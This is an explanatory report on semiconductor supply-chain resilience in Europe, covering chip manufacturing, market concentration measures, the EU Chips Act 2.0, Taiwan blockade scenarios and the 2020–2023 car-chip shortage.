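# Semiconductor supply-chain resilience and the place of microchips in European AI and digital policy

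## How chips are made and where

A microchip, or semiconductor, is a small piece of silicon that carries an electronic circuit. The circuit is made of tiny switches called transistors, and an advanced chip holds many billions of them. Chips run phones, cars, factory machines, hospital equipment and the data centres behind artificial intelligence (AI). Factories in East Asia make most chips, American companies design most of the advanced ones, and the European Union (EU) buys far more than it produces. Shortages that began in 2020 stopped car production lines, and EU governments then began to treat their reliance on foreign chips as a strategic weakness. The EU responded with the European Chips Act of 2023, and in June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a successor.

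The digital transition is the EU's programme for moving its industry, public services and infrastructure to digital technology by 2030. All of that technology runs on chips, and European Commission staff call them "critical enablers" of the transition in the *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which accompanied the June proposal. Much of the public data on Europe's chip industry comes from the Commission, which also writes the policy, so outside figures are useful where they exist.

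### Kinds of chip and kinds of company

Logic chips process data and memory chips store it. The most common memory chip is DRAM, a computer's working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. An AI chip is a logic chip designed for the matrix arithmetic used in machine learning, and the best-known type is the graphics processor, or GPU. A microcontroller combines a small processor, some memory and connections on one piece of silicon, and usually controls a single thing, such as a car's brakes.

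Engineers sort manufacturing processes into generations, called nodes, and label each in nanometres (nm), or billionths of a metre. The label once matched the size of a part of the transistor, but it no longer measures anything on the chip. The European Commission describes it as mainly a marketing and benchmarking term. A lower number still means a newer process with denser circuits, which do more calculation for the same electricity. Leading-edge chips come from nodes of 7 nm or below and go into AI systems, high-performance computing and flagship phones. Mature-node chips come from nodes of 28 nm or above and go into cars, machines and power supplies. Nodes such as 16 nm fall between the two. Mature nodes are still useful to carmakers, for example, who want cheap parts that tolerate heat and stay on sale for as long as the car does.

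An integrated manufacturer designs chips, makes them in its own factories, called fabs, and sells them. A fabless company designs and sells chips but owns no fab, and a foundry makes chips to other firms' designs. Some firms fit more than one category, such as Samsung, which makes its own chips and also works as a foundry.

### An AI chip

Nvidia introduced the H100, an AI chip, in 2022 and has since released faster models. The company, based in Santa Clara, California, is fabless, meaning that it designs chips but has other firms manufacture them. Its engineers decide what the chip should do, describe the circuit in code, simulate it and turn it into a layout of some 80 billion transistors, using specialised software mostly from American firms. The layout has to follow the rules of a particular process at a particular foundry, so Nvidia must choose its manufacturer long before the design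 is ready.

Nvidia chose TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, to make the H100. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan on a variant of its 5 nm process. This stage, called the front end of production, forms the circuits on a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 30 centimetres across. The factory, or fab, lays down a thin film of material, covers it with a light-sensitive coating, and projects the pattern for one layer of the circuit through a mask. The projection step is called lithography, and only the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines needed for the finest patterns. Other machines then etch away the unwanted film or implant atoms of other elements to change how the silicon conducts. The cycle repeats for each layer, dozens of times for a leading-edge wafer, which commonly spends three months or more in the fab.

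The H100 chip is so large that only about sixty fit on a wafer, and a speck of dust can ruin any one of them. The share of chips that work is called the yield. When the yield is low, the fab has fewer chips to sell to cover the cost of the wafer.

The back end begins when a machine cuts the wafer into separate chips. Most chips then need only packaging and testing. The H100 also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because it can calculate much faster than ordinary memory can deliver data to it. To make HBM, a memory maker stacks several DRAM chips and joins them with vertical wires through the silicon. The stack can sit millimetres from the processor and exchange data with it over a thousand or more lines at once. SK Hynix of South Korea supplied HBM for the H100. The other established makers are Samsung, also of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. In Taiwan, TSMC mounts the processor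 and the memory stacks side by side on a slice of silicon containing the wiring that connects them. After testing, the finished packages go to the companies that build servers.

For leading-edge chips, the EU depends entirely on American designs and on fabs in Taiwan and South Korea, according to the European Commission. European companies contribute mainly by supplying machines and materials.

### A car microcontroller

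The microcontroller that reads a car's wheel sensors and adjusts its brakes may well begin in Europe. STMicroelectronics, a Franco-Italian integrated manufacturer, is one of several European companies that sell such chips. It designs its newer ones around a processor core licensed from Arm, a British firm, and makes them at 28 nm in its own fab at Crolles, near Grenoble. The front-end steps are much the same as in Taiwan, with fewer layers and older machines. One difference is that the chip needs built-in memory that keeps the program when the car is off. Such memory is hard to combine with the smallest transistors on the same silicon, which is partly why car microcontrollers lag several nodes behind phone processors.

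Back-end work is often done outside Europe. STMicroelectronics has packaging and test plants in Malaysia, among other countries. Machines there cut the wafers, seal each chip in plastic with metal contacts and test it at high and low temperatures. The chip then goes to a parts supplier such as Bosch in Germany, which solders it into a control unit and sells the unit to a carmaker that may never have dealt with the chip company.

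Chipmakers commonly send wafers abroad for packaging and testing. The European Commission reports that for mature-node chips, this work happens largely in Asia. This makes trade statistics harder to interpret. A chip fabricated in France and packaged in Malaysia can be recorded as an EU import from Asia, and the Commission acknowledges that its import figures mostly reflect the last stage of production.

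Many European car chips are fabricated outside Europe. Infineon of Germany and NXP of the Netherlands own fabs but buy newer microcontrollers from foundries, including TSMC. The European Commission considers EU microcontroller production robust from 40 to 90 nm but sees weaknesses below 40 nm. TSMC is building a fab in Dresden with Bosch, Infineon and NXP that should add production at 28 and 22 nm, and eventually at 16 and 12 nm.

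### Why production is slow to build and hard to move

According to the European Commission, a leading-edge fab can cost $20 to 30 billion up front. Most of that money is spent on machines. Fabs that use older processes cost less, though the budget for the Dresden fab still exceeds €10 billion.

Bringing a new fab into production takes years, even for an experienced company. TSMC announced its first fab in Arizona in May 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024. In Dresden it broke ground in August 2024 and planned to start production towards the end of 2027. The building must be almost free of dust and vibration and have its own supplies of ultra-pure water and gases. Machine makers have long order backlogs, so buyers must wait for equipment. Engineers then tune hundreds of process steps until the yield is high enough for commercial production.

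A fab has to run close to full capacity because its costs barely fall when orders do. Idle machines lose money fast, so owners have little reason to keep spare capacity for other people's emergencies. Companies that are already large have an advantage because they spread the costs over more wafers.

A customer can seldom switch to another fab within months. The design follows the first foundry's rules, so engineers must rework the layout, order new masks and test the result. Carmakers also want long reliability trials before they accept an existing part from a new plant. A rival foundry cannot easily copy the process either. The European Commission stresses that much of the knowledge comes from years of practice, and that staff carry it in their heads and companies guard it as trade secrets. A new site also lacks the chemical suppliers, repair firms and trained engineers found around each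 big manufacturer.

The Commission cites Intel, which struggled to win foundry customers despite having fabs, capital and decades of experience with its own processors. TSMC's Arizona plant is a partial counterexample. Production can move when the company that has the knowledge decides to move it, though in this case it took more than four years. A newcomer with a subsidy but without that knowledge faces a much harder job.

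### The size of the market

Worldwide chip sales reached $795.6 billion in 2025, up 26.2% from 2024, according to the final count in *Global Semiconductor Market grows 26% in 2025 to $796B* by World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS). WSTS is a non-profit body of chip companies that compiles the industry's sales data. The European Commission's June 2026 papers give $700.9 billion for the same year because, according to a footnote, Commission staff used a WSTS forecast from spring 2025, before most of the year's sales had happened. The European Parliamentary Research Service's October briefing, *Chips act 2.0* (2026), gives the correct figure of $796 billion.

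The briefing's projection of $1.51 trillion for 2026 is also out of date. It comes from WSTS's spring 2026 forecast, but on 1 December WSTS raised its estimate to about $1.8 trillion and forecast about $2.6 trillion for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (2026). Reported sales already account for most of the 2026 total. WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026) put first-half sales at $702 billion, and Chen (2026), in *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter*, reported another $517.7 billion for the third quarter. Sales in the last three months would have to reach roughly $580 billion to meet the new estimate. The 2027 forecast is less certain because it has no reported sales behind it, and WSTS, which revised its 2026 forecast by about $290 billion in six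 months, could easily miss 2027 by more.

Memory accounts for most of the jump. The research firm Gartner (2026), whose August estimate for the year was lower at $1.56 trillion, expected memory to rise from 27% of chip revenue in 2025 to 54% in 2026. Its figures imply that sales of all other chips will grow by about 22%, far short of doubling. Higher prices also raise revenue, and WSTS attributed part of memory's growth in 2025 to better pricing, so the number of chips sold may grow much less than revenue.

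Estimates of AI's share of the chip market vary with what forecasters count. Gartner attributes 36.5% of 2026 chip revenue to AI data centres and expects that share to exceed 53% by 2030. The European Commission prefers a February 2025 forecast by the consultancy IBS, in which AI-related chips exceed 70% of the market by 2030. "AI-related" is probably the wider category, since it can include chips for phones and cars, so the two forecasts may differ less than they seem to.

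Little of the boom has reached Europe so far. WSTS found that sales there grew by 6.7% in 2025, compared with 31.4% in the Americas and 45.4% in the Asia-Pacific region excluding China and Japan.

### What Europe makes and what it lacks

European chipmakers sell mostly into the slower part of this market, where they are strong. Infineon and STMicroelectronics are large producers of power chips, which switch and convert electricity in cars, chargers and wind turbines. Some of these chips use silicon carbide, which withstands higher voltages and temperatures than plain silicon. STMicroelectronics is developing a large silicon carbide site in Catania, Sicily. Both companies, along with NXP, are also leading suppliers of microcontrollers. Bosch makes sensors with tiny moving parts that detect acceleration or pressure. ASML has a unique position in lithography equipment, and Europe also has strong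 research institutes. The European Parliament's science and technology panel (STOA, 2025) estimates that the sector provides about 200,000 direct jobs and more than a million indirect ones.

The EU's gaps are in leading-edge chips and memory. No foundry in the EU makes leading-edge chips for outside customers. Intel makes them at Leixlip in Ireland, on a process one generation behind the newest, but uses the output for its own products. The European Commission estimates capacity there at 35,000 wafers a month. Europe therefore has machines and skilled staff that can make advanced chips, but an American company decides how they are used. The EU has no significant capacity to make memory of any kind, including HBM.

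Europe also lacks large fabless companies such as Nvidia or Qualcomm. The European Commission, which has an interest in making the case for its own bill, calls the capacity to design leading-edge chips for mass production "virtually non-existent" in the EU. Packaging is another weak point, as none of the world's twenty largest contract packaging and test companies has its headquarters in the EU.

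Europe's lack of chip designers and its lack of foundries are linked. A leading-edge fab needs enormous orders to stay full, and those orders come from companies like Nvidia. Europe's own big chip users cannot replace them. *EU's strengths and weaknesses in the global semiconductor sector*, a paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, identifies the car industry as a key driver of EU demand, and cars largely use mature-node chips. The Commission believes that even together with factory automation, aerospace, defence and telecoms, the car industry buys too few chips to sustain a manufacturing base by itself, especially at more advanced nodes.

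## Concentration, dependence and vulnerability

Debates about Europe's chip supply often conflate concentration, dependence and vulnerability. A market is concentrated when a few places or firms make most of the product. A buyer is dependent when it relies on outside suppliers for something it needs. A dependent buyer is vulnerable if a halt in supply would cause it serious loss because it could not find a replacement in time.

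Concentration, dependence and vulnerability can each exist without the others. The European Commission reports that companies based in the EU have about 92% of the market for lithography machines. That market is extremely concentrated, but Europe is the seller, and chipmakers abroad depend on it. A carmaker that buys a standard part from a dozen foreign firms depends on imports, but it is not very vulnerable to losing one of those suppliers.

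The EU's case for intervening in the chip industry needs all three. The Commission's Chips Act 2.0 proposal of June 2026 ties reliance on the United States and Asia to a higher risk of supply disruptions, coercion and shocks to European industry. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A few places make most of the world's chips.
2. Europe depends on those places.
3. Europe could not replace their output in time if it stopped.
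4. An interruption is likely enough to be worth paying to guard against.

The evidence for the first three premises is strong for leading-edge chips and memory, but weaker for mature-node chips. The last premise rests mostly on political judgement, especially about Taiwan.

### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal suppliers score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same score.

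In 2023 Taiwan had 77% of the world's foundry capacity at 7 nm and below and South Korea had the other 23%, according to figures from the research firm IDC that the European Commission cites. The index is therefore:

77² + 23² = 5,929 + 529 = 6,458

That is equivalent to a market with about one and a half equal suppliers. Memory capacity is more spread out. In 2023 South Korea had 41.9% of it, China 20.8%, Japan 20.4%, Taiwan 10.3%, the United States 2.7% and everyone else 3.8%. The squares of these shares add up to an index of about 2,730, equivalent to between three and four equal suppliers. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800, but they apply it to rival firms, and there is no agreed threshold for countries.

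The concentration score depends on whether it classifies suppliers by company headquarters or factory location. Micron, one of the three big makers of DRAM, is an American company. Yet the United States has less than 3% of memory capacity, because Micron makes much of its memory abroad, including in Japan. An earthquake in Japan and a US export ban would affect different parts of the industry, and a single index cannot show both risks.

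Measured concentration also depends on how the market is defined. The 77% figure covers only foundries, so it excludes the chips that Intel makes for itself. Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at 62%, while the European Commission puts it at over 90% in the same document that gives the 77% figure. The three figures probably cover different nodes and companies, so together they are not evidence of a trend.

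More seriously, the index does not account for the risk that two suppliers fail together. Taiwan and South Korea are close neighbours on the same shipping routes, and a war in the region could cut off both. For a buyer worried about that war, they are nearly one supplier, and the relevant score is closer to 10,000 than to 6,458. The index also leaves out who the buyers are, how much stock they hold and how long a replacement would take, so it cannot measure dependence or vulnerability.

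The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes the best public data on the wider industry. *The chip landscape* (OECD, 2025) found that China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States had 87% of the world's working wafer capacity in September 2025. The ten largest companies had about half. The OECD measures capacity as the number of wafers a fab could start each month, converted to a standard 8-inch size. This measure ignores chip type and yield, so a wafer of simple power switches counts as much as a wafer of AI processors.

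The country with the most capacity differs by chip type. China leads in power chips and in logic chips at 20 nm and above. South Korea leads in the main types of memory, with 4.58 million wafers a month to China's 2.37 million. In logic below 20 nm, Taiwan has 1.55 million, the United States 0.84 million and China 0.39 million. The OECD treats these figures as rough indicators. Many fabs can make several types of chip and are counted in full under each, and its database lists no chip type for 375 fabs.

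### Why production clustered

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied memory makers from the 1970s to the early 1990s and found that costs fell by about 20% each time a firm's cumulative output doubled. Firms learned about three times as much from each chip they made as from each chip a rival made. The company with the most orders therefore tends to get the best yields and the lowest costs, which help it win more orders.

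This explains the dominance of a few companies better than that of a few countries, because Irwin and Klenow also found that knowledge spread to foreign firms as readily as to domestic ones. Preliminary estimates from newer data in Goldberg and colleagues' *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2024) are compatible with this finding. They show a smaller learning effect than is commonly assumed and large spillovers across borders through licensing, foreign investment and customers who work closely with foundries. The paper also found that government support had been vital to the industry's growth, so past subsidies, as well as economics, help explain where the industry is located today.

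High fixed costs, like learning, increase concentration because they lead companies to build a few large plants. The average fab for logic below 20 nm can start 72,000 wafers a month in the OECD's standard units, compared with 47,000 for older logic. Some planned memory fabs would handle 330,000 to 450,000. A newcomer has to fill a plant of that size while established rivals still have spare capacity. In *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance*, the market-research firm Yole Group puts average use of foundry capacity at 73% in 2025 and expects 70 to 75% over the next few years.

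Supplier networks tie the industry to particular places, because a new fab is cheaper to run near existing ones. The European Commission says this pattern developed over decades. Companies also tend to build in their home countries. In the five largest chipmaking economies, domestic firms own most of the capacity, which the OECD suggests may be because they know the local rules and contractors. In Singapore, Malaysia and Ireland, however, foreign companies built most of the fabs, so a government without a national champion can still attract production.

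New investment is mostly going to the same economies, though not always in the same proportions. If all the plans for logic below 20 nm go ahead, the United States will add 0.62 million wafers a month and Taiwan 0.47 million. Taiwan's capacity, now nearly twice that of the United States, would then be about 1.4 times as large. In older logic, China plans to add 0.81 million wafers a month, three times as much as Japan and Germany together plan to add.

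### What Europe buys from abroad

The EU used €55 billion worth of chips in 2024 and imported €43.6 billion of them, according to consultants' figures that the European Commission cites. The Commission says EU production supplied 22%, although these totals give just under 21%. China and Taiwan supplied 35% of the imports.

These totals leave out chips that arrive inside finished servers and phones, so they understate Europe's reliance on foreign leading-edge production. They overstate it for mature-node chips, since some of the "imports" began as wafers in European fabs. They also don't subtract Europe's own chip exports. The European Court of Auditors (2025) put the EU's trade deficit in chips at almost €20 billion in 2021, when European plants were running at full capacity.

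Dependence is deepest in leading-edge chips. American vendors sold 96% of the AI chips bought in the EU in 2024, and they rely mainly on fabs in Taiwan. Intel's leading-edge plant at Leixlip in Ireland is a partial exception, and the European Commission notes that it also has some foundry capacity at 16 nm. If Taiwan's output stopped, Leixlip could keep making Intel's processors for servers and PCs, but it could not start making Nvidia's AI chips because Nvidia designed them for TSMC's process.

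Europe has no comparable exception in memory chips. South Korea, China and Japan hold 83% of capacity, and demand from AI data centres already exceeds what the world's memory fabs can supply.

Europe is much better placed in mature-node chips, where the European Commission is worried partly about the future. China's share of global capital spending on chips rose from 6.8% in 2012 to 42.3% in 2024, before falling to 36.5% in 2025. A glut of cheap Chinese chips could drive European producers out of business and create a dependence that does not exist today. Because this is a forecast about competition, supporting it takes different evidence from showing that Europe is vulnerable now.

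Packaging is already a weak point, so a fab in Europe does not guarantee Europe a supply of finished chips. China and Taiwan have 58.2% of the world's contract packaging and test plants, and South-East Asia has another 12.5%. In October 2025 China blocked exports of chips that the Dutch company Nexperia had fabricated in Europe and packaged in China, and European carmakers warned that they might have to stop production.

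### Four figures for Europe's share

EU bodies put Europe's share of the chip industry at 8.1%, 8.8%, 9.8% or "less than 10%". The 8.1% figure refers to factories, while the others are in monetary terms. The newest figure, 8.8%, comes from an annex to the European Commission's yearly review of the digital transition (European Commission, 2026). The accompanying *2026 State of the Digital Decade package* (European Commission, 2026) rounds it to 9%.

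| Share | Year | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1% | 2023 | Front-end wafer capacity located in the EU | European Commission, impact assessment |
| 9.8% | 2022 | Value of the whole supply chain | European Court of Auditors |
| Less than 10% | Not given | Revenue of companies with headquarters in the EU, across the whole chain | Chips Act 2.0 proposal |
| 8.8% | 2025 | Revenue across the whole chain, €93 billion for the EU | European Commission, digital review |

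The EU's share of world chip capacity counts fabs by location, so it includes Intel's fab in Ireland. Its share of revenue depends on where companies are based, so it excludes Intel's revenue but includes ASML's machine sales, which do not count towards capacity. The Chips Act 2.0 proposal is loosely worded where it states that the EU "produces less than 10%" of the world's semiconductors, because according to its footnote the figure includes revenue from machines, materials, design software and licences as well as from chips.

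The measures can differ greatly. China has more than 26% of the world's foundry capacity but only about 6% of revenue from finished chips, according to Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026* (2026). Adding up revenue across the whole chain also counts some money twice. For example, the money Nvidia pays TSMC to make a chip is counted in TSMC's revenue and again in Nvidia's, as part of the price Nvidia charges its customers.

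The 9.8% for 2022 and the 8.8% for 2025 do not reliably show a loss of one percentage point, because yearly changes in currency conversion can alter past figures, as the European Commission warns. The 8.8% may also be too high. It accompanies an estimate that global revenue grew by 8.0% from 2024 to 2025, whereas the industry's own count shows chip sales rising by 26% in dollars. The two totals cover different things and use different currencies, but those differences may not explain such a wide gap.

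Capacity figures are also hard to compare. The OECD puts EU capacity at about 2 million wafers a month, sixth in the world and just ahead of Singapore, while the European Commission gives 1.07 million for 2023. The OECD converts everything to 8-inch wafers, but the Commission probably counts in 12-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area.

Capacity inside Europe is a better guide to the risk of an interruption than revenue, because a company headquartered in Europe may make its chips elsewhere. But most of Europe's 8.1% share of capacity makes power chips, sensors and microcontrollers, and those fabs could not replace Nvidia's chips if data-centre operators lost access to them.

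### Whether Europe could replace lost supply

New fabs take years to build, and the OECD found little scope for existing fabs elsewhere to make up a shortfall. A fab set up for analogue or power chips cannot make logic or memory chips, and even two fabs at the same node may run processes that are not interchangeable.

A fab's ability to switch products depends on the type of chip it makes. Of the 48 fabs in the OECD's data that can make logic chips below 20 nm, 96% make nothing else. The figure is 88% for the main kinds of memory. About three quarters of the fabs that make older logic chips can also make other types, so their owners can change the mix when the market changes. Lost production is therefore hardest to replace in the most concentrated parts of the industry.

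A chart from the EU's Joint Research Centre, reproduced by the European Commission, comes closest to measuring vulnerability directly. It plots how concentrated the EU's imports of each product are against how far EU production could replace them. Imports of DRAM and some kinds of processor and controller are both highly concentrated and hard to replace. The chart uses 2023 data and doesn't show how long replacement would take, so a product that Europe could replace in three months may look the same as one that would take three years.

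Buyers of mature-node chips have more options, especially since foundries had idle capacity in 2025. They risk a costly delay while they switch suppliers, but a large enough stock could cover much of it. A builder of AI data centres could not realistically stockpile enough chips to last the years it would take to replace TSMC.

### A blockade of Taiwan

Governments worry most about a supply interruption in Taiwan. A conflict there could cost the world around 10% of its GDP, according to the European Commission. The estimate probably comes from a January 2024 study by Bloomberg Economics, reprinted in The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*. Bloomberg put the loss at 10.2% in the first year of a war between China and the United States, and at 5% for a year-long blockade without a war. The Commission mentions "potential blockades" just before its estimate, so a hasty reader could easily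 mistake the 10% for the cost of a blockade, which is about twice Bloomberg's figure.

Bloomberg Economics updated the study in February 2026 and now estimates the global loss at 9.6%, or $10.6 trillion, for a war and 5.3% for a blockade. EU GDP would fall by 10.9% in a war.

A blockade of Taiwan might begin quietly, with China declaring that its customs law applies around the island and sending its coast guard to inspect ships. A full blockade would stop chips from leaving and keep out the fuel and materials the island's fabs need. Bloomberg Economics expects stocks of chips to run out within weeks. Factories that make phones, servers and cars would then slow down worldwide. South Korea could still make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but much of it would have no processors to be packaged with. If the fabs had stood idle, exports could take months to resume after the blockade ended.

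The model turns this story into numbers through three channels: missing chips, lost trade and falling financial markets.

| Assumption or result | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output of phones and other advanced electronics | 60% | 75% outside China |
| Fall in output of cars, home electronics and similar goods | 30% | 65% outside China |
| Trade between the United States and China | 50% tariffs | Stops |
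| Tariffs between US allies and China | 25% | 50% |
| Duration | One year | One year |
| Loss of GDP, world | 5.3% | 9.6% |
| Loss of GDP, China | 8.9% | 11% |
| Loss of GDP, United States | 3.2% | 6.6% |

Most of the result depends on the assumption that output falls in proportion to the supply of chips. Losing Taiwan would remove 62% of cutting-edge logic capacity and 31% of the rest, so the model cuts production by about the same percentages. Industries that use chips directly account for 5.3% of the world's output. A fall of 30 to 60% in those industries would reduce world GDP by 1.6 to 3.2%. The rest of the estimated 5.3% loss in world GDP has to come from knock-on effects, such as carmakers buying less steel, and from tariffs and financial markets.

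In practice, companies would make the loss smaller by rationing scarce chips to their most profitable products, redesigning others and using up stocks. The loss could also be larger, because some Taiwanese chips have no substitute and a product that lacks even one chip cannot be sold. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war would cost more than 15% of world GDP if every industry that uses chips stopped completely.

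The assumption that a blockade lasts a year is harder to defend. Bloomberg Economics chose that length for simplicity and expects a real blockade to end much sooner, because other countries would break it or China would lift it. The German Marshall Fund's *If China Attacks Taiwan* includes a milder scenario in which China tries to quarantine the main ports, American warships escort merchant ships through, and the conflict ends within weeks. Stocks might cover much of such a short interruption.

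Losing Taiwan's chips would do serious but limited damage to Europe's car industry. Taiwan supplies about 18% of carmakers' chips worldwide. Bloomberg Economics estimates that losing them would put up to 1.9 million vehicles at risk at BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen in 2026. The estimate falls to about a million by 2030, as more advanced production starts up in the United States and Europe.

Bloomberg Economics calls the probability of a blockade low but gives no number. It considers the most likely of its five scenarios to be a further rise in tension that stops short of a crisis and costs the world 0.2% of GDP. Even a small probability of a blockade matters because the losses would be so large. If the chance of a year-long blockade were 1% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the expected loss would be roughly $60 billion a year worldwide.

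That sum would still be a poor guide to what Europe should spend, because it measures all the harm from a blockade and a new fab would prevent only part of it. A plant in Dresden making 16 nm chips would keep some car factories open, but it would not replace TSMC's AI chips, reopen the shipping lanes or stop share prices from falling.

### Mutual dependence and deterrence

Europe and Taiwan depend on each other for chips, which is one objection to the EU's argument. TSMC cannot make its most advanced chips without ASML's machines, and *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains*, from the Italian international affairs institute IAI, describes a "deep interdependence" between the two chip industries. This is a good reason to think that Taiwan will not choose to cut Europe off, but few people fear that it will. In a blockade, China would interrupt the supply, and Europe's leverage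 over TSMC would not help against China.

China also has reason to avoid a blockade, which Bloomberg Economics estimates would cost it 8.9% of GDP, nearly three times the American loss. According to the "silicon shield" argument, Taiwan's place in the chip industry helps protect it because an attack would ruin the attacker too. The 2024 study that The Day reprints similarly concluded that the cost gives every side a strong incentive to avoid a crisis. If so, moving production out of Taiwan could weaken the shield and make an attack more likely.

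The shield is real, but its strength is hard to judge. *Costly Conflict*, from the United States Institute of Peace, accepts that China's economy would suffer badly but says nobody knows how much harm Xi Jinping, China's leader, would accept. Bloomberg Economics considers an invasion most likely if Beijing came to believe that Taiwan was about to separate for good, and in that case economic losses might matter little. It also thinks China holds back partly because an invasion could fail, a risk unrelated to chips.

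The shield may also be weakening. Bloomberg's estimate of China's own loss in a war fell from 16.7% of GDP in the 2024 study to 11% in the 2026 one. Part of the drop may come from a change in method, as the newer model assumes that China would stop exporting its chips and keep them for its own factories. China is also building more fabs, which gives it more chips to keep. European policy has little influence on any of this. The production planned for Dresden is too small and too far from the leading edge to change what an attack on Taiwan would cost Beijing. The large American fabs now under construction are more likely to do so.

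## Shortages and their causes

Since 2020, the EU has been through two chip shortages that were not caused by a deliberate attempt to cut off its supply. A shortage exists when buyers want more chips at the current price than makers can deliver. Chipmakers respond partly by raising prices and partly by rationing. They put customers in a queue, ship part of each order and give priority to the buyers they most want to keep. The lead time, the wait between order and delivery, is therefore often a better sign of a shortage than the price.

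Chip shortages that do not result from a hostile act usually have one of two causes. Buyers may misjudge how many chips they will need, cancel orders, and find that fabs cannot catch up when they change their minds, which is mainly what happened in the car-chip shortage of 2020 to 2023. Or one group of buyers may outbid everyone else for capacity that is already full, which is the main cause of the memory shortage that began in 2025. Better forecasts and bigger stocks help against misjudged demand, but they do much less for a phone maker that knows how much memory it needs and cannot afford it. The interruption at Nexperia in October 2025 was different because it followed from government orders.

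### Car chips, 2020 to 2023

When the pandemic closed car plants and showrooms in spring 2020, carmakers expected a long slump. They and their parts suppliers sharply cut their chip orders and stocks, according to *Missing chips cost EUR100bn to the European auto sector* (Duthoit and Lemerle, 2022), a study for the insurer Allianz. Meanwhile, people who had to work and study at home were buying computers, and chipmakers gave electronics companies the capacity that carmakers had released. Computer sales in the last quarter of 2020 were 26% higher than a year before.

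Car sales recovered in the second half of 2020, much sooner than the industry had expected. Carmakers went back to their suppliers and found the fabs full. Even when a foundry accepted a new order, the wafers took months to make. Volkswagen warned in December 2020 that it would have to cut production. By February 2021 the typical lead time for chips had reached 15 weeks, the longest since 2017. Politics also played some part. In September 2020 the United States restricted sales to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, and some of SMIC's customers moved their orders to other foundries, which had no spare capacity.

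A series of fires and power cuts also disrupted chip production. In October 2020 a fire damaged a fab owned by the Japanese company Asahi Kasei. In February 2021 a winter storm cut off the electricity in Austin, Texas, and closed fabs owned by Samsung, NXP and Infineon. In March a fire broke out at a plant owned by Renesas, a Japanese company with about 30% of the world market for car microcontrollers. Renesas expected to need at least 100 days to return to normal production. A power cut at a TSMC fab later ruined 30,000 to 40,000 wafers.

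The accidents did surprisingly little damage to the chipmakers themselves. *Understanding Interactions Between Chip Architecture and Uncertainties in Semiconductor Supply and Demand* (Kanungo, Mubarik and colleagues, 2023) collects estimates of $286 to 357 million for Samsung, $171 million for Renesas, about $100 million each for NXP and Asahi Kasei, and $28 to 35 million for TSMC, or roughly $700 million in total. The accidents prolonged the shortage by removing supply when no other fab had any to spare, but they did not start it. Volkswagen's warning came before the storm and the Renesas fire.

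Many of the missing parts were cheap. The European Commission calls the lack of car microcontrollers a defining feature of the crisis, and Duthoit and Lemerle point out that most car chips use nodes from the 1990s and 2000s. The wafers TSMC lost in the power cut at its fab for older processes were worth less than $1,000 each, compared with $4,000 to $5,000 for those Samsung lost in Texas. A modern car contains about 1,400 chips or more, and Duthoit and Lemerle put their total value at just over $600, or about 40 cents per chip. But a car can't be sold without its brake controller, so Ford parked thousands of unfinished vehicles at a racetrack in Kentucky while it waited for parts.

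Carmakers would have paid several times the normal price for a 40-cent chip. Paying more could move them up the queue, but it could not add capacity within months, and few companies would build a fab to make parts that normally sell for so little. Expensive chips also ran short, including graphics processors, which cryptocurrency miners were buying in bulk.

Carmakers also could not use whatever chips were available. Kanungo and colleagues modelled a company that sells processors with 4, 8 and 16 cores and must order them before it knows what customers will want. When each chip could fill only one kind of order, swings in supply and demand that the researchers considered realistic cut the company's profit by more than three quarters. Designs that could serve several kinds of customer, such as a 16-core chip that the company can also sell as an 8-core one, avoided nearly half the losses. The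 model describes computer processors, and swapping parts is even harder for carmakers because of long reliability trials.

### The bullwhip effect

A swing in car sales caused a much bigger swing in orders to the fabs. Supply-chain researchers call this amplification the bullwhip effect, because a flick of the wrist makes a large wave at the far end of a whip.

Suppose a carmaker uses 100 chips a week and keeps two weeks' worth, 200 chips, in stock. Car sales fall and it now needs only 80 a week. Its target stock falls to 160, so it takes 40 of the week's chips from the storeroom and orders the other 40. When sales recover, it has to buy the 100 chips it uses that week and another 40 to rebuild its stock, so it orders 140. The rule behind these numbers is:

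order = this week's use + 2 × (this week's use − last week's use)

A change in use therefore reaches the supplier three times as large, and a 20% fall in demand becomes a 60% fall in orders. If the parts supplier between the carmaker and the chipmaker also keeps two weeks' stock, the swing grows again:

| Week | Chips the carmaker uses | Carmaker's order | Parts supplier's order to the chipmaker |
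|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 100 | 140 | 260 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 20 |

In week 2 the parts supplier has more chips than it wants, so it orders none. In week 4 it orders 260. Yet each column adds up to 460 over the five weeks, so a fab that made a steady 92 chips a week could have kept everyone supplied. The chipmaker can't know this in week 2, when it has only an empty order book and an electronics company's request for the capacity.

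The example assumes that chips arrive in the week the buyer orders them. Real deliveries take months, so a buyer who guesses wrong needs much longer to correct the mistake. Once a shortage begins, a company that expects to receive half of what it orders has a good reason to order double, and the chipmaker cannot easily distinguish the extra orders from real demand. When supply improves, the extra orders disappear. By 2023 the shortage had largely ended, and Kanungo and colleagues were describing a glut.

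Forecasting specialists are not much more accurate than the companies. Kanungo and colleagues compared leading research firms' projections of annual chip revenue with the actual figures for 2018 to 2021. The projections missed by $30 to 40 billion a year, even though the firms made them when the year was already half over.

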